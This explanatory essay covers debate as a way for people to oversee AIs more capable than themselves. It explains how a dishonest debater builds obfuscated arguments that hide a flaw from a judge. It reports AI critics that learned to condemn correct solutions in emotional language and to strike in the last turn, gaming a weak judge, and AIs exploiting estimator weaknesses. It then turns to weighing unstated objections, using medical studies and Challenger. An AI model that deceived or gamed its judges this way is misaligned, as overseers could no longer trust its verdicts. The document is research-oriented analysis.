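Anna tells her colleagues that a plan is wrong but that she can't say where. Someone who knew nothing about the plan, or who had a grudge against its makers, could say the same thing. Researchers who study how people might supervise AIs more capable than themselves have found a version of this problem precise enough to analyse, and they have tested it on human judges.

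### How debate is supposed to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs through debate. Two AIs argue before a judge about the answer to a question, and training rewards the winner. The three hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. If so, the AIs would learn to give true answers, even to questions that the judge could not answer alone.

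*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates the need with Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office but drafted state laws. Legislators passed the laws without noticing a few phrases that gave him enormous power. They could not have studied every clause, but they could have judged a dispute about one phrase if a lawyer as skilled as Moses had pointed to it and explained what it did.

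Debate could save the judge a lot of work because arguments branch. Suppose an answer rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for twenty levels. The bottom level has 2²⁰ claims, or just over a million. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the two claims directly beneath it must be wrong, so the critic attacks a wrong one, then a wrong claim beneath that, and so on. After twenty choices, the judge has to check only one small claim.

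This works only if the critic knows at every fork which branch contains the mistake. The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know. With such debaters, a judge with little time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers didn't expect real AIs to have unlimited power, but they hoped that shortcuts would let an AI find the mistake in arguments too long for anyone to write out.

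### Debates between people

By the end of 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had tested the idea with people in place of the AIs. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, before laypeople recruited online as judges. To find judges who were careful but could not solve the debated problems themselves, the test required them to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

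The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later gave it whatever meaning was convenient. With AIs, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate. With people, the researchers used a teammate instead, who had seen the debate only up to that point.

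Dishonest debaters also exploited the scoring by overstating their confidence. Suppose the right estimate for a claim is 98% and a dishonest debater offers 99.99%. A judge who favours whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true will favour the dishonest debater 98 times in 100. The researchers switched to a rule under which the heavy loss in the other two cases outweighs the small gains in the 98.

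Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for one tactic, which they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, although neither knew which step was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published no count of how often the tactic beat the honest side, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so the experiments show that the tactic exists but not how often it would succeed.

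### How to hide a flaw from yourself

To build such an argument, a debater starts with the answer they want to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and it has to be substantial enough that wrongly accepting it would help support the answer. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both of these points in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater will probably have made several false assumptions without knowing which ones are false.

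Barnes and Christiano give a version in pure logic. Let F be the false answer, and let A be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together they imply F, so at least one is false. Only the second is false if A is true, and only the first is false if A is false, because logicians count "if P, then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false.

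The debater then takes another 50–50 statement, B, and defends the first claim with two more:

- If B is true, then A is true.
- If "if B, then A" is true, then A is true.

When A is true, both of these are true. When A is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which. The debater splits the second claim in the same way with a statement C. There are now four claims, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false. The honest debater is certain that F is false but has to rate every claim about 99.9% likely, much like Anna with her thirty-step plan.

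### The same words against a sound proof

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that mathematicians made by multiplying two large primes, which they challenged others to find. Suppose the debaters can't find them and are arguing about whether the number has any smaller factors.

The honest debater says that it does, and uses a standard test that can detect this without finding the factors. The argument has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma guarantees that the test is never wrong about such numbers.

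The dishonest debater says that it doesn't. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the debater notes that the smaller factor, if there is one, must be below the number's square root, and splits that range at a point X chosen so that the factor is equally likely to be in either part. The argument again has two parts, that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could soon find the factor by repeatedly dividing the range, and nobody in the debate can find it. So the honest debater can only tell the judge, "One of these two claims is wrong, and I don't know which." The dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the test.

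Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also correct. If one claim in 1,024 is false and the judge checks 50 at random, there is a 95% chance that all 50 are true. Finding no mistake is only about 1.05 times as likely with a sound argument as with an obfuscated one. To do much better, the judge would have to check most of the argument, which would leave little reason to hold a debate.

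Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 itself would fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, while mistakes in a short proof are fairly easy to find. So if an opponent can't point to a mistake in the proof, the judge has some reason to trust it, but the honest debater's failure to point to a factor is no reason to think there isn't one. Fantl's comparison of the amateur and the expert rests on the same principle. When a doubter can't find a flaw, the judge needs to know whether that person would have found it if it existed.

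In the physics debates, the honest debater often could not establish this, because the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

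One reader of *Debate update* proposed that both debaters write out their whole case in advance, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was meant to handle longer ones. Another reader suggested a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. But the honest debater's only evidence might be a feeling, developed over many physics problems, that this approach is messy, and a lay judge can't check that feeling.

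### What experts can't unpack

The problem can arise even without trickery. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. The argument is much longer without the expert's concepts, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. The expert may also have good reason to trust those concepts because they have worked many times before, but that track record doesn't appear in the argument.

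The neonatal nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example would have made poor debaters. Even when an infant was ill, an opponent could have persuaded a lay judge otherwise by citing a textbook on adult infections, whose signs can be the opposite of those in infants.

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many cases. Debate suits the first kind but probably works badly for the second, which AIs have a great deal of because they learn from enormous amounts of data. An AI reviewing an alignment plan might recognise it as bad, having learned what bad plans are like, but be unable to find the faulty step in any version of the plan that people can follow. It would then be in Anna's position, and a judge who rewarded only checkable criticisms would train it to withhold such judgements.

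The researchers concluded that people can trust a debate only when a debater could find a flaw by searching, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. This reduced the problems they thought debate could handle from the class PSPACE to a much smaller one, MA, which roughly contains the problems whose answers somebody can prove in writing at a manageable length. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like that.

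### Letting the critic give odds

One response, considered in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is to let the critic challenge the other debater to solve similar problems to which the critic secretly knows the answer. In the RSA case, the critic could multiply two primes and ask whether the smaller one is above or below some number. If the other debater did no better than chance, the judge would learn that its confidence about RSA-2048 was worthless. The post presents this as a partial remedy that works in some examples and fails in others.

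In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed another, called prover–estimator debate. In outline, it works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each claim, without having to name one that is false.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
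4. They examine that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach something that a person can judge.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers an obfuscated argument with 100 claims, one of them false, and the estimator rates each claim 99% likely. If we assume for simplicity that the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the answer. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and it loses even though nobody has found the flaw.

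But a dishonest estimator could also rate each claim 99% likely when all 100 are true. Each estimate would be only one point too low, which is extremely hard to expose, and the sound argument would also come out at 37%. The protocol therefore also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not overturn the conclusion. Instead of a chain of 100 claims, an honest prover could offer ten independent measurements, any seven of which would be enough. If the estimator rates each one 99% likely to be right, the conclusion is still more than 99.99% likely.

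Irving also requires that the argument be compact and that the prover know how to answer the claims in it correctly. Without the second requirement, the prover could use algebra to manufacture a large amount of independent evidence about any problem, and so make its argument look stable.

This probably does not solve the problem in the debates that prompted it. Barnes and Christiano wrote that a single error among many claims could undermine the whole of an honest debater's physics argument, so those arguments were not stable, at least in the form the debaters gave them. A physicist might be able to reach the same answer by several independent routes, but not for every problem. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense too, and people trust the long ones only because they have been carefully checked.

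The protocol suggests that Anna's colleagues should ask whether every step of the plan has to hold. If they all do, a small doubt about each step amounts to a serious objection, even if she can't say which step is flawed. The confession rule has no independent safeguards once the company stops reviewing.

A game can also have a good solution that training never finds. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AIs on prover–estimator games and found that the AIs did not settle into the honest play that the theory predicts. Some learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, while others settled into play that conveyed no information.

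### Training AIs to debate

Results from simpler kinds of debate have been better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that judges are more accurate when the AIs have been trained to debate. A 2023 attempt found no significant improvement.

Several newer experiments used a weaker AI as the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI. Debate did better on problems in code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was already fairly capable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when researchers trained a single AI to earn high scores from an AI judge on mathematics problems, the scores kept rising while the answers' accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced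 this problem.

None of this shows that obfuscated arguments are rare. Irving has said that the experiments since the original paper were too weak to detect them, and he hopes for more experiments with people and sets of problems designed to provoke such arguments.

Training can easily produce an AI critic that makes empty objections. In July 2026 researchers described training runs in which one AI solved competition mathematics problems, a second criticised each solution, and a third, weaker AI judged whether to accept it. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if it was correct. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the weak judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer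 reply. A stronger judge was also swayed, but more slowly. The solutions kept improving, but the judge's verdicts became a poor guide to which ones were right.

The researchers blamed the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. They suggested a large penalty for criticism that the other side can prove baseless. That would discourage false claims about a particular step, but it would do less to deter a critic who says only that there must be an error somewhere, because nobody can prove that claim baseless without checking the whole solution.

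### Judges who make the same mistake

In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, met Yudkowsky for a 90-minute public discussion at the ILIAD conference. They began by listing their disagreements, then discussed in depth how people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky recounts in *Cat-Belling Problems* that he kept asking what happens when human judges all tend to accept the same bad arguments.

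If 1,001 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a question, the majority will almost certainly be right. If they instead share the same misconceptions, so that everyone is right on 60% of questions and everyone is wrong on the other 40%, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding more judges won't help. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to learn the length of the Emperor of China's nose by asking people who have never seen him.

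Yudkowsky then asked Irving to imagine judges who decide by flipping coins. Debate obviously wouldn't work with them, so he asked what property judges need besides freedom from shared bias. By Yudkowsky's account, Irving called it a good question and said he might have to get back to him. One commenter remembers Yudkowsky also asking whether various GPT models had the property, and Irving having no clear answer.

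The simplest answer from readers of the essay was that verdicts have to be correlated with the truth, which coin flips are not. That is necessary but not enough, because the debaters choose the arguments. Judges who are right about 60% of ordinary arguments may be right about far fewer of those a capable AI picks for their persuasiveness. Another reader pointed out that some things are harder to check than to produce. For example, the reader expected to trust a program they had written themselves more than one written by an AI, which might contain side effects chosen to deceive them.

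A third reader mentioned a partial remedy for shared mistakes, the "surprisingly popular" method. Each judge gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will agree, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predict that 75% will say so. Then 35% say it isn't the capital, compared with a predicted 25%, largely because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people get it wrong. The method therefore picks the correct answer, that Philadelphia isn't the capital. It can't help when none of the judges knows the truth.

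Another commenter accepted that debate would fail with an average member of the public as judge, but denied that this problem was specific to debate. Human researchers working on alignment without any AIs would disagree too, and somebody would have to decide between them. The commenter therefore proposed assuming an unusually patient and discerning judge, and treating how to get such a person into the job as a separate problem. Someone who could work out an adequate plan by reading, thinking and corresponding might also be able to judge a debate about plans, and would make much faster progress that way. The commenter conceded that nobody knows how to measure this kind of discernment, and doubted on other grounds that debate would work, because the AIs would be either too weak to have good ideas about aligning a superintelligence or strong enough to subvert the arrangement.

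Yudkowsky answered that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would be smart enough to fool him about whether it had. He also cited an essay contest as an example of capable people choosing badly between arguments. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had offered $50,000 in prizes for essays disputing its estimates of a 2050 median date for human-level AI and a 5% risk of catastrophe. According to Yudkowsky, all the prizes went to essays arguing for later dates and lower risks, although an earlier essay had explained, almost entirely correctly, why the 2050 estimate was too late.

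Commenters on *Cat-Belling Problems* disputed even this. One identified the earlier essay as Yudkowsky's own and quoted a passage in which he mostly expected that enlarging GPT-3 would stall at a model not much better than GPT-4. Another pointed out that the 2050 estimate was the middle of a range from 2025 to 2100, which implied even odds that AI would arrive before 2050. Both sides had published their arguments years earlier, and much of the evidence had since come in, but careful readers still disagreed about who had reasoned better.

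## How much should an unstated objection change a decision?

A company can treat an objection as evidence without knowing the reason for it. The company needs to know the likelihood ratio, or how much more often the critic objects to flawed proposals than to sound ones. Nobody has measured this for critics of alignment proposals, but medical researchers have measured it for doctors who sense that something is wrong with a patient and can't say what.

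### Six children with a missed infection

In 2004, doctors in Flanders filled in a form for each of 3,890 children with a recent illness, at the end of the consultation and before seeing any test results. They recorded whether the history and examination suggested something serious, and separately whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, compared the forms with hospital records.

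The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six (33%) and about 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%). Dividing the first percentage by the second, before rounding either, gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5.

If the doctors had acted on every gut feeling, they might have caught two of the six missed cases, and they would have raised 44 false alarms. So about 96% of the gut feelings were wrong despite the high ratio, because very few of the children had a serious infection. The general rule is

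odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio.

The odds that one of these children had a serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying those odds by 25.5 gives about 1 to 22, which matches the two correct gut feelings and 44 false alarms. An objector who is usually wrong may therefore still be worth hearing if the flaw is rare and terrible.

The ratio of 25.5 depends heavily on two children. If the doctor hadn't had a gut feeling about one of them, the ratio would have been half as large. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.0. Van den Bruel and colleagues also found that one of the strongest influences on a doctor's gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones. Some of the doctors' skill may therefore have been in listening to someone who knew the child.

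### Weaker results elsewhere

Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, studied 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of those children, compared with 26% of the rest. These children were also more likely to go into hospital over the next month (1.8% against 0.7%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9). But the link between gut feeling and hospital admission almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for recognised warning signs, such as wheezing.

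The English clinicians may have defined gut feeling more loosely than the Flemish doctors, who reported gut feelings in only about 3% of cases. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at gut feelings about children who did not seem very ill, they still found no clear link with hospital admission, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a strong one.

An objection should therefore count only for what it adds to what the company has already considered. Suppose the company has lowered its estimate of the confession rule because the rule relies on human reviewers. If Anna's unease comes from the same fact, lowering the estimate again would count that fact twice.

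Other studies have mostly found ratios of around 3. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) found a ratio of 3.1 for serious bacterial infections among 162 feverish children in a hospital emergency department in Riga. The ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but with so few children the difference could be due to chance. In 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling was right, the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign. The doctors' feeling that a child was fine was more informative, since they reported it 8.8 times as often for children without a serious bacterial infection as for children with one. A company might learn more by asking its experienced reviewers which proposals they feel comfortable with than by waiting for them to complain.

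In Spain, 155 family doctors recorded their feelings about 1,487 adult patients. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, found a ratio of 2.8 for cancer and other serious diseases. Of the doctors' alarms, 12% had proved right after two months and 18% after six, because more patients had been diagnosed by then. A critic's apparent accuracy can likewise depend on when someone checks the objections.

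*Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice* (Yao, Kaneko and colleagues, 2023) combined four studies. Doctors had a gut feeling about 40% of the patients who had cancer and 15% of those who did not, a ratio of about 2.7. None of the studies met all of the review's quality criteria. An earlier review, *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020), reported that such feelings became more predictive as doctors gained experience and got to know the patient. The Flemish doctors' feelings, however, were no more accurate when the doctor was more senior.

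If a company had to guess a ratio for an experienced critic, 2 or 3 would be a better starting point than 25. Even that could be too high, since few alignment researchers get as much feedback as doctors do.

### Two critics

A company could use such a ratio to estimate how likely a proposal is to have a fatal flaw when a critic objects to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of every 1,000 proposals, or 5%, have a fatal flaw. Critic A objects to 60% of the flawed proposals and 30% of the sound ones, and never gives a reason. That makes 30 objections to flawed proposals and 285 to sound ones, so when A objects, the chance of a fatal flaw is 30 in 315, or about 10%. Critic B also objects to 60% of the flawed proposals but to only 10% of the sound ones. That makes 30 objections to flawed proposals and 95 to sound ones, so when B objects, the chance is 30 in 125, or 24%.

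| Critic | Objects to flawed proposals | Objects to sound proposals | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw if the critic does not object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 2 | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% | (never happens) |

Someone who objects to every proposal never misses a flaw, but the chance of a flaw is still 5% after they object, so the company learns nothing from the objection. A and B catch the same number of flaws, so the company can distinguish them only by how often each objects to sound proposals.

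### When is a delay worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a proposal has a fatal flaw, C the cost of delaying a sound proposal, and L the loss that the company avoids by delaying a flawed one. On average, delay costs (1 − p)C and saves pL. The company should delay when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. Before anyone objects, the chance of a flaw is 5%, so the company should go ahead. After B's objection the chance is 24%, so the company should delay. After A's objection it is 9.5%, just under the threshold, so the company should still go ahead.

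That last answer is sensitive to the starting figure. If the company had started from 6% instead of 5%, A's objection would have raised the chance to 11% and justified a delay, and nobody can estimate the starting figure that precisely. It is safer to work out which starting figures would let the critic's opinion change the decision. For B, they run from about 2% to 20%. Below that range the company should go ahead even if B objects, and above it the company should delay even if B does not. For A the range is only about 5% to 16%.

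Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the good treatment does someone who has the disease and harm is the damage it does someone who doesn't. This is the same formula, with L as the benefit and C as the harm. They add that the threshold should reflect how much the patient minds each outcome, so two patients with identical test results may reasonably choose differently.

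With an AI system, the people who decide may not be the people who would suffer. Suppose only a third of L would fall on the company and its customers, and the rest on everyone else. A company that counted only that third would put L at three times C and the threshold at 25%, and would go ahead despite B's objection.

L also depends on whether anyone would find the flaw during the delay, since a month's delay avoids little if nobody does. Anna is at a disadvantage here because she can't tell the searchers where to look. Chen's objection to the scoring rules would raise p much more than hers and make the delay more useful.

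### Spending a week looking first

The company may also be able to look for the flaw before it decides. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor has a test available. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change what the doctor does.

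Suppose the delay in question is a month, and the company could first spend a week on a search that costs 0.3C. The search would find half of all fatal flaws, and it would never condemn a sound proposal, because anyone could check the flaw it claimed to find. After A's objection, the company's choices have these average costs:

- Going ahead at once costs 0.86C, from the flaws that it lets through.
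- Delaying for the month costs 0.90C, from holding up proposals that were sound.
- Searching for a week, then going ahead if nothing turns up, costs 0.73C.

A's objection justifies a week's search, which with these numbers is the best choice whenever the chance of a flaw is between about 7% and 13%. At 5%, the chance before anyone has objected, the search isn't worth the money. At 24%, the chance after B's objection, the company should begin the month's delay immediately, because a week's search that found nothing would only lower the chance to 14%, which is still above the threshold for delay.

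If the week's work turns up nothing after A's objection, the chance of a flaw falls from 9.5% back to 5%, and the company can go ahead. The same reasoning can end a delay. Suppose a month's work would find three-quarters of all fatal flaws. If the company delays because of B and the month's work turns up nothing, the chance falls from 24% to 7%. B may still feel just as uneasy, but the company has already counted that feeling, so another month would be justified only if B had noticed something new.

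### Several objectors, or one nobody knows

Suppose another critic, as good as B, also objects. If the two judged the proposal independently, the company should multiply the odds of a flaw by 6 twice, which raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 65%. But the critics may have discussed the proposal with each other. Suppose the new critic repeats B's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half. Once B has objected, the new critic will object to 80% of flawed proposals and 55% of sound ones, a ratio of about 1.5. The second objection then raises the chance of a flaw only from 24% to 31%.

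Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed a similar problem for numerical estimates. They showed that sources with positively correlated errors are only as informative as a smaller number of independent sources. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, n equally precise sources are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers are equivalent to fewer than two independent advisers, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

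Alignment researchers read the same essays and often work in the same few places, so their hunches about a proposal may not be independent. Similarly, two doctors in Flanders who had both listened to the same worried mother would not have provided two independent warnings. A company considering a proposal could ask each researcher for a verdict before they talk to one another, and ask what each had already read or heard about it. This would keep their conversations from influencing the verdicts, but their shared education still could.

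Suppose a newcomer with no track record objects, and the company thinks the newcomer is equally likely to resemble A, B or the person who objects to everything. The company should average the three rates of objection, which gives 73% for flawed proposals and 47% for sound ones, a ratio of about 1.6. Averaging the three ratios, 2, 6 and 1, would give 3, which is too high because someone who has just objected is more likely to be the sort of person who objects a lot. The newcomer's objection therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to just under 8%, which is enough to justify the week's search but not the delay.

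Waiting for a track record could take a long time. If 5% of proposals have fatal flaws, a critic who reads a hundred will encounter about five flawed ones. Van den Bruel and colleagues had data on more than three thousand children whose examinations were reassuring, but only six of those children had a serious infection, so the top of the confidence interval was still ten times the bottom.

### Smaller steps and larger ones

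Every action has its own C and L, so the same hunch may justify one action and not another. English cancer guidance works this way. NICE's *Helping GPs make an early diagnosis of cancer*, from the body that advises the health service on treatment, sets out a threshold of a 3% chance of cancer for urgent referral to a specialist. The threshold is lower for children, and for cancers the family doctor can test for without a referral. Yao and colleagues calculate that a doctor's gut feeling is enough to raise the chance to 3% if at least 1.15% of patients with such symptoms have cancer.

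Van den Bruel and colleagues thought that when an inexperienced doctor had a gut feeling about a child, the doctor should have to examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague, and tell the parents what to watch for. They did not recommend sending every such child to hospital, which could have meant many needless visits. The company could do much the same for Anna by rechecking the scoring rules and showing the proposal to another reviewer. It could also keep secretly recording a few jobs after the ordinary reviews stop, and agree on what those recordings would have to show for it to halt the long jobs.

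Cancelling the proposal for good requires a much higher chance of a flaw. If cancelling a sound proposal would lose 20C and cancelling a flawed one would avoid a loss of 30C, the chance of a flaw would have to exceed 40%, and neither A's objection nor B's would be enough.

A company that gives hunches no weight may not get rid of them. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe family doctors who left their gut feelings out of referral letters because specialists dismissed such feelings, or who chose tests that needed no specialist's approval. Researchers whose managers accept only stated reasons could similarly produce a weak technical argument to support a strong feeling, and the company would then judge that argument instead of the hunch behind it.

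### When the stakes are enormous

As L grows, the threshold C/(C + L) shrinks towards zero. If a flawed proposal could lead to human extinction, someone might put L at a million times C, which would make the threshold about one in a million. Any hunch from anyone can then seem enough to stop any plan. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the money.

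But with a threshold that low, the hunch doesn't change the decision. The company started from a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, which is 50,000 times the threshold, so it should have delayed before anybody objected. It should also delay if B reads the proposal and is happy with it, since the chance of a flaw is then still 2.3%. Anna's unease is evidence about p, not about L. If she argues that the company must stop because the worst outcome would be so bad, anyone could make the same argument against any plan for a powerful AI, whether or not they felt uneasy about this one.

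The more important reply is that delay can have enormous stakes as well. While the company waits, a less careful competitor may release a dangerous system. Suppose that either failure would be a catastrophe of size D. If the proposal is flawed, a delay has a chance q of preventing the catastrophe. Whether or not it is flawed, the delay adds r to the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from somewhere else. Delay then prevents pqD of expected loss and causes rD, so it is worthwhile when

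p > r / q.

D cancels out, so if q is 50% and r is 5%, the threshold is again 10%, no matter how many lives are at risk. The difference between A and B matters as much as it did before.

The dangers of acting and waiting don't always balance. If no competitor is close, r may be almost zero, and then the company should delay on a very slight suspicion, or on none. If r is larger than q, no suspicion could justify a delay, since p can't exceed 100%. The formula only shifts the argument from the size of the catastrophe, which both sides can invoke, to r and q, which they can try to estimate. Those estimates may also be hunches, so a manager who feels sure that a rival would behave recklessly needs a track record as much as Anna does.

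If the company drops the confession rule, it will need another way to supervise the long jobs. Suppose the best alternative has a 15% chance of a fatal flaw, and that such a flaw would do equal harm in either plan. A's objection raises the confession rule's chance of a fatal flaw from 5% to about 10%, so it is still the better plan. B's objection raises it to 24%, so the company should switch. Before switching, it should ask B to read the alternative, which may have drawn fewer objections only because fewer people have looked at it.

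## Should an organisation stop for a concern that cannot be proved?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against the hot gas inside, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. NASA launched anyway, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

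The night before the Challenger launch, engineer Roger Boisjoly took part in a telephone argument about whether to go ahead. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA staff had asked him to put a number on his concern. He had said that he couldn't, but that he knew the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base."

Boisjoly was much better placed than Anna. He could name the part that worried him and explain how it might fail. A year earlier, a shuttle had flown after a run of freezing nights, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Gas had blown past two of the main seals and blackened the grease behind them. But he couldn't say how likely a seal was to fail at a much lower temperature. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the colder flight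 had been far worse.

### How the burden of proof moved

Thiokol's engineers first suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. By the main conference, at 8:45 pm, Thiokol was recommending against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's recommendation was therefore enough to stop the launch.

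Morton Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager present asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation against launching.

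Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "the roles kind of switched", and that he and his colleagues had looked for proof that the motor would fail. They could not find any. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that they could never have found it, because five of the seals held even on the flight that killed the crew.

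Statisticians later used the record of earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger launched, and about 2% at 60°F. With a risk of 13%, nobody could have proved either that the launch would fail or that it was safe, so the decision would have gone against whichever side had to prove its case. But waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, so NASA had good reason to wait if losing the shuttle and its crew would be more than about nine times as bad as a delay.

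Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. One Thiokol engineer remembered the conference as an ordinary review of whether the shuttle was ready, and Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their paper with Boisjoly, find these denials hard to believe. They argue that NASA's managers could have thought Challenger ready only if they presumed it would succeed unless the engineers showed it would fail.

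Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, made the more reasonable complaint that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Under such a rule, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. This was a fair objection to a permanent limit of 53°F, but not to waiting until the afternoon. The engineers had turned a worry about one cold morning into a general rule, which made it much harder to agree with them.

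### Why a hunch did not count

Diane Vaughan's *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) summarises years of research on the decision to launch Challenger. NASA's engineers used intuition freely in the laboratory, but they had to support a launch recommendation with numbers. This rule was meant to prevent launches based on optimism. On 27 January the participants applied it to a recommendation not to launch, and so demanded measurements from conditions in which no shuttle had flown. Vaughan thinks hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, though she admits this is easier to see in retrospect.

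The engineers' case was poor by NASA's standards. They had assembled their charts in a hurry and had not reviewed them as a set. Some charts came from presentations that had supported earlier launches, and one set of data suggested that the seals would hold at 30°F. According to Vaughan, some engineers favoured launching, and all but two agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers. The same engineers had also recommended flying after earlier flights came back with damaged seals, and each time they accepted some damage, the next instance looked more normal.

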